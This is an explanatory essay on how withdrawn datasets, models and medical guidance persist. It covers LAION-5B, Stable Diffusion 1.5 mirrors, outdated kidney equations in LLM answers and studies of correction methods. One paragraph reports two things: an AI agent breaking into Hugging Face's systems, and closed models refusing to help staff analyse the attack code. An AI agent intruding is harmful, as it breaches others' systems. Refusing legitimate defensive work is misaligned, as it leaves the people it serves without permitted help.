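Withdrawing training data doesn't remove existing copies either. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of about 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained video of people walking across its campus. Critics had objected that the people shown had not agreed to be included. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and found that researchers had kept using both withdrawn datasets. Copies remained available elsewhere, and people had already built new datasets and models from the withdrawn data.

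The *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022) describes hundreds of papers based on systems trained with retracted data. It discusses having an independent steward oversee a dataset for as long as it exists, but expresses doubt that anyone would fund the work or that academics would get much credit for it.

LAION-5B is a partly encouraging case, because its makers replaced it. It was a list of more than five billion links to web images, with captions, that many developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed and urged anyone still using the old list to switch.

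Anyone with an old copy of the list could replace it with the new one. A model already trained on the old list was much harder to correct, because its weights don't record which image contributed to which number. A review that includes a retracted trial is easier to repair, since the reviewers can leave the trial out and recalculate. A model's developer would usually have to retrain it, or try to reduce the data's influence without being able to confirm that it was gone.

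### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its page disappeared

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was trained partly on a selection of LAION's images, according to DeepInfra's description (*stable diffusion v1 5*). The company Runway published it on Hugging Face and later took the page down. Programs that fetched the model by its old name then got an error. A user who wanted to train the model further described the problem on Hugging Face's forum (aki0327, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*), and a reply pointed to another page with the same content.

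Many copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 were available besides Runway's original. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file identical to Runway's and a smaller one. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, from a mirror by flishh, warns that the original is "now deprecated" and says the mirror has no connection with Runway. Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5* is a version for Apple devices, and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov* is a version for the OpenVINO software toolkit. The version for Lucid, a programming library, was made from a community copy rather than from Runway's page, so the model has kept spreading without the original.

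Runway could take down its copy of the model without telling anyone else to stop using theirs, so the removal alone does not make the model a withdrawn default. But if a developer removed a model because it was dangerous, existing copies would work just as well as the copies of Runway's model do.

Hugging Face could have done more than Runway because it hosts many of the copies. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) calls the site a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. In an earlier dispute over this model, recorded in the discussion *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff responded to a takedown request by labelling Runway's page as having disputed rights. They waited for a formal legal request and reserved the right to disable the page, but it stayed up until Runway removed it.

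A hosting site can hide a page, put a warning on it, or write to the uploader. It can also find exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes that are the same for identical files. Comfy-Org's main file has the same hash as Runway's, so a search would find it. Comfy-Org's smaller version has a different hash, as does any fine-tune. To find those, the site would have to rely on names and voluntary tags or compare the weights.

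Such measures would affect new downloads most. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads on Hugging Face, so labelling a few popular copies of a faulty model could warn most people about to download it. Hugging Face has no control over files on a hospital's own disks or on other sites. It also can't check whether people who saw the warning acted on it.

### The case for copies nobody can withdraw

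Many users of open models consider this permanence an advantage. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists a desire for greater control among the reasons for open models' growth. A company with its own copy doesn't have to finish testing a replacement by someone else's deadline. A downloaded fine-tune keeps working after a provider retires the base model. The developer who needed to process Canadian users' data in Canada could run an open model on a computer there.

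People who hold copies of a model's weights can also repair it without waiting for its developer. Llama 3.1 Instruct was worse than its predecessor at general knowledge questions in Turkish, scoring 27.7% compared with 30.8%. Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned the older version on about 16,700 Turkish examples, and adding that fine-tuning to the newer version raised its score to 43.2%. In Malagasy, the same method raised the score from 27.6% to 32.3%. Meta did not have to approve or work on either repair, and a provider of hosted models might never have considered those languages worth the effort.

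A provider's own restrictions sometimes lead users to run an open model instead. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but their safety rules blocked the work. Staff then used a compressed copy of the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, as The AI Wire reports.

Researchers need old models to stay unchanged so they can repeat experiments. Comfy-Org gives testing legacy models as one reason for keeping Stable Diffusion 1.5. Artists may simply prefer an old model's pictures. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user asked for that version back because its pictures looked more artistic and less polished than those of its successors, and a reply linked to mirrors. If the user is wrong to think the replacement is worse, nobody is likely to come to harm.

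These are good arguments for letting people keep old copies, but they are weaker when the copy is part of a product that affects someone else. The vendor's freedom to repair the model doesn't help a patient whose discharge letter leaves out a drug if the vendor has never heard of the fault. People who want an old version because of the fault can also keep it, and neither the developer nor a regulator can take it from them.

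Keeping a withdrawn model for study is different from leaving it in service. NIDDK still publishes the 2009 kidney equation for reference. Comfy-Org similarly keeps Stable Diffusion 1.5 available, with a note on the web page that the model is several generations out of date. But a product that already contains the model won't display that note.

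## Withdrawn medical advice inside language models

Replacing an old model with a new one doesn't necessarily remove a withdrawn medical rule. The new model has usually been trained on much of the same text, and most of what people wrote about a rule may date from before experts withdrew it. A hospital with the newest model and no outdated software could still get the 2009 kidney equation in an answer.

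### From training text to an answer

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of text, and the software adjusts the weights to make what actually came next more likely. Suppose a passage about kidney function has just reached the formula. In the training data, n₁ such passages continue with the old equation and n₂ with the new one. If the model gives the two continuations probabilities p₁ and p₂, training tries to minimise:

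loss = −(n₁ log p₁ + n₂ log p₂)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the loss is lowest when p₁ = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂). With 900 passages that use the old equation and 100 that use the new one, the model would give the old equation a probability of 90%.

Time alone corrects this slowly. If people wrote the same amount about eGFR every year and all switched equations in 2021, then by 2026 there would be 12 years of text with the 2009 equation and five with its replacement. The new equation would appear in 29% of the passages, and its share would not reach half until 2033. Articles that criticise the race term often print the old formula too, which adds to its count. The real balance is less predictable, because developers filter their data and give some sources more weight. A model is also more likely to give the new formula if the question asks for a race-free equation.

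Developers then train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings, which can favour the current rule. When somebody asks a question, the output depends on the model's weights and on all the text it is given, including instructions and documents. It also depends on how the software chooses among possible continuations. If the model gives the old equation a 60% probability and the current one 40%, software that always picks the most likely continuation will give the old equation every time, while software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities will give it in about three answers out of five.

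Web search and retrieval change only the text given to the model. Search adds pages from the internet, whatever their quality, while retrieval draws on a chosen collection, such as a hospital's guidelines. Later training changes the model's weights, so it can help even when the model is given no document.

### What four chatbots got wrong in 2023

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude with nine questions, each asked five times. Two doctors checked all 45 answers from each model for discredited claims about race and found some from every model.

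When the researchers simply asked how to calculate eGFR, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race. Some answers justified this with a claim about Black people's muscle mass. Omiye and colleagues call the claim false, although Williams defends a version of it. In answers about lung capacity, the models brought up race only when the question mentioned a Black man or woman. One GPT-4 answer gave normal values for Black people that were 10–15% lower than those for white people of the same age and size. The models also invented several kidney and lung equations.

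Many of the errors appeared in only some of the five runs. If a model gives a race-based answer 20% of the time, five runs have a 33% chance of missing it, so five clean runs are weak evidence that the model doesn't give such answers.

GPT-4 also had almost no chance to learn the new kidney equation, because most of its training data ended in September 2021, the month the kidney task force reported. The American Thoracic Society published its advice on lung equations even later, in 2023.

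### Later tests of the same error

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate eGFR for 20,000 made-up patients with random ages, sexes and creatinine levels, each labelled Black or white. They then fitted the answers to the CKD-EPI formula to find the multiplier that each model in effect applied to Black patients. The last column applies that multiplier to an estimate of 18.

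| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | An estimate of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| 2021 equation | None | 18.0 |

GPT-4 and Claude would have moved this patient above the waiting-list cut-off of 20. Claude's result is harder to excuse because that version dates from October 2024, three years after the withdrawal. But neither model reliably applied any published formula. Their average estimates were 112 and 109, compared with 97 from the 2009 equation and 93 from the 2021 one. Han and colleagues also found racial bias in the models' estimates of lung function.

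All three models are now old. No published study seems to have repeated the 2023 kidney and lung questions on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how often current chatbots still bring race into their answers unprompted.

Newer tests cover related questions. AIMS's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed*, from a Stanford laboratory, had 13 models judge whether medical answers relied on harmful race-based reasoning. AIMS lists the 167-item test as saturated, which normally means scores are too high to separate the best models. But a model that can spot this reasoning in a finished answer may still use it in its own answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) covers six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, but it examines pain treatment, not the choice of equation.

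### Old guidelines and retracted papers

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of withdrawn advice. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions based on changes between versions of medical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

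GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. It chose the other two wrong answers 3% of the time, so most of its wrong answers were outdated advice. GPT-4o chose outdated advice only 8% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions.

Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping sharply at the date a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer advice appears less often in the training text, which fits the simple counting model above.

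The models were much worse at identifying when a recommendation changed. The researchers asked them whether old and new recommendations applied in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at about the right year in under 4% of cases. A doctor reviewing an old chart couldn't rely on GPT-5 to tell whether a treatment had followed the guidelines of the time.

Retractions are harder still, because a paper's original text can't mention a retraction that came later. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without internet access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. They would probably do worse on obscure papers,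 whose retractions attract less comment.

Given titles and abstracts, the same models made only 28 false claims of retraction in a test of 34,070 articles. This is a weak result, because a program that always answered "not retracted" would have made none. Thelwall did not measure how often models base medical advice on retracted papers, but these models could seldom have warned a reader about one, and a database of retractions is a far better check.

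### Deprecated functions in program code

In programming, by comparison, the right answer is usually clear. When the maintainers of a library (a collection of ready-made functions) deprecate a function, they normally name its replacement. PyTorch, a library for building AI models, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, and replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021.

In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 such replacements from eight libraries and found 28,125 places where real programs used either the old or the new function. They cut each program off just before the line containing the function and asked seven models to continue it. The table shows how often four of the models chose the deprecated function, counting only answers that used one of the two.

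| Model | After outdated code | After current code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen, 6 billion parameters | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The weights are the same in every column, so the difference comes from the surrounding code. These models could usually produce the new function, and did so when the surrounding code was current, but they used the old one when that code was outdated. The percentages cover only the fewer than a quarter of answers that used either function.

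Deprecated functions were especially common where the replacement worked in almost the same way. Many PyTorch functions had only been renamed, and the models used the old name about 50% to 70% of the time. For NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, the rate was below 20%. By this reasoning, kidney equations should be a hard case, because the old and new ones take the same blood result and appear in almost identical sentences.

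Programmers are also slow to update, and eventually replaced only 22% of outdated uses in an earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues. Old programs therefore continue to provide context that leads models to write more old code, which may later become training data.

GPT-3.5 and the other models in the study are several generations old, and current ones may do much better. The deprecated function is also occasionally the right choice, since a project that has to use an early version of PyTorch may not have the replacement.

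### Missing knowledge or an old document

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for a blood-sugar target, and it answers 80 to 110 mg/dL. The model's weights may favour the old rule, or somebody may have left a 2005 insulin protocol in the assistant's document collection. The hospital can find out by asking the same question with and without the protocol:

| Answer with no document | Answer with the old protocol | Likely cause | First thing to fix |
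|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Old rule | The weights favour the old rule | Supply the current guideline |
| Current rule | Old rule | The model is following the protocol | Replace the protocol |

A newer model could solve the problem in the first row, but it might follow the old protocol just as closely. Teaching models to ignore documents that conflict with their training would be a mistake, because the documents are sometimes right. A European laboratory may have good reasons to use the 2009 kidney equation, and an assistant that switched to the American one without saying so would cause a new error. The assistant should instead follow the local rule and point out that it differs from other current advice.

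Giving a model both the old and new guidelines doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to recommendations. They gave the models each old recommendation together with evidence from its updated version, then checked whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included all the new advice.

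| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, recognised nearly every change but left out part of the new advice in more than a fifth of its answers. For example, an answer might recommend a new drug but omit the restriction on who should get it.

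Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, mostly from the small Qwen model, and judged 144 incomplete. They considered only 61 of those clinically wrong, so omissions aren't always dangerous. GPT-5 had extracted the guideline changes and graded the main results. The clinicians were stricter than GPT-5 about completeness, so the automatic grading probably didn't exaggerate the problem.

The Qwen model did better when a guideline removed a recommendation (72.0% complete) than when it replaced one with another (41.1%). The model only has to drop the old advice after a removal, but after a replacement it also has to get every detail of the new advice right.

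### How well the corrections work

The easiest correction is to add an instruction. Zeng and colleagues told the Qwen model to give the updated evidence priority over older advice. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that included all of the new advice hardly changed. An instruction like this is worth adding, but it reduced the share of answers with outdated content by only about a quarter.

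Wang and colleagues also found that adding an instruction worked poorly for code. Replacing the deprecated function's name directly and letting the model rewrite the rest of the line worked much better, fixing over 85% of cases in every open model tested. A program can recognise a function name exactly, but outdated medical advice is harder to catch this way because a doctor or a model can phrase it in many ways.

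Search has had mixed results. In a comparison by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current guidelines without search, 85.3% with one search tool and 76.6% with another. In one failure, the tool returned the right guideline along with other pages, and the researchers attribute the wrong answer to the conflict between them.

Supplying the exact formula is much more effective. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) used a test that asks for 55 kinds of medical calculation from patients' notes. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 82% when the prompt included the formula. Without it, some of the errors came from confusing versions of a formula, such as the 2009 and 2021 kidney equations.

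But the supplied formula has to be correct. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the test's own calculators, including a value of 0.7 instead of 0.9 for men in the 2021 kidney equation. If that value is κ, as it appears to be, the 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 would get a result of 14.6 instead of 19.7.

Further training and direct editing both aim to change what the model answers when it isn't given a document. Further training uses many new examples, while editing tries to change the answer to a particular question and leave everything else alone. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with retrieval on a small Qwen model, using 1,992 cancer-staging cases and HealthBench Professional, a set of broader tasks from real clinicians' chats.

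| Update | Cancer staging | Broader clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Retrieval with CARE | 60.0% | 0.195 |
| Training on grouped cases | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Training in three other formats | 61.5–62.7% | 0.237–0.253 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Editing did the most harm to the model's other abilities. The editing method RECIPE improved cancer staging almost as much as the best training did, but the broader score fell by 60%. Training worked best when each exercise grouped several similar patients and asked the model to match them to a shared list of answers, perhaps because the model had to learn how the cases differed. Even so, the updated model got more than a third of the staging cases wrong.

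Retrieval also lowered the broader score, so hospitals should test an update on ordinary work as well as on the advice that changed. The result doesn't mean that they should avoid retrieval, because a model this small may be easier to distract than a leading one.

The safest way to correct an equation is to stop relying on the model's memory of it. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), two Qwen models read patients' notes and passed the values to fixed, hand-written calculators. About 97% of the answers were right on the 440 cases the calculators covered. When the models had to recall the formula and write their own program, they got only 40% and 58% right.

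The hospital still has to keep the calculator current, or it will go out of date as the old blood analyser did. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend making the formula's source and version an explicit input.

### Tests with outdated answers

The tests that developers use to compare models can preserve withdrawn advice. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues checked the same 55 calculators that Krohn-Grimberghe had examined and found that newer guidance had replaced four of them. One was the MDRD kidney equation, which includes a race term. The test still counts the equation's results as correct, so training a model to score well would reinforce the equation.

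An outdated answer key can also make a successful update look like a failure. After the best training in the study by Huang and colleagues, the model's score on an older set of lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. The guidelines had changed since the answers were written. On lung cancer cases marked against current guidelines, its score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. A developer who looked only at the older test might well have cancelled the update.
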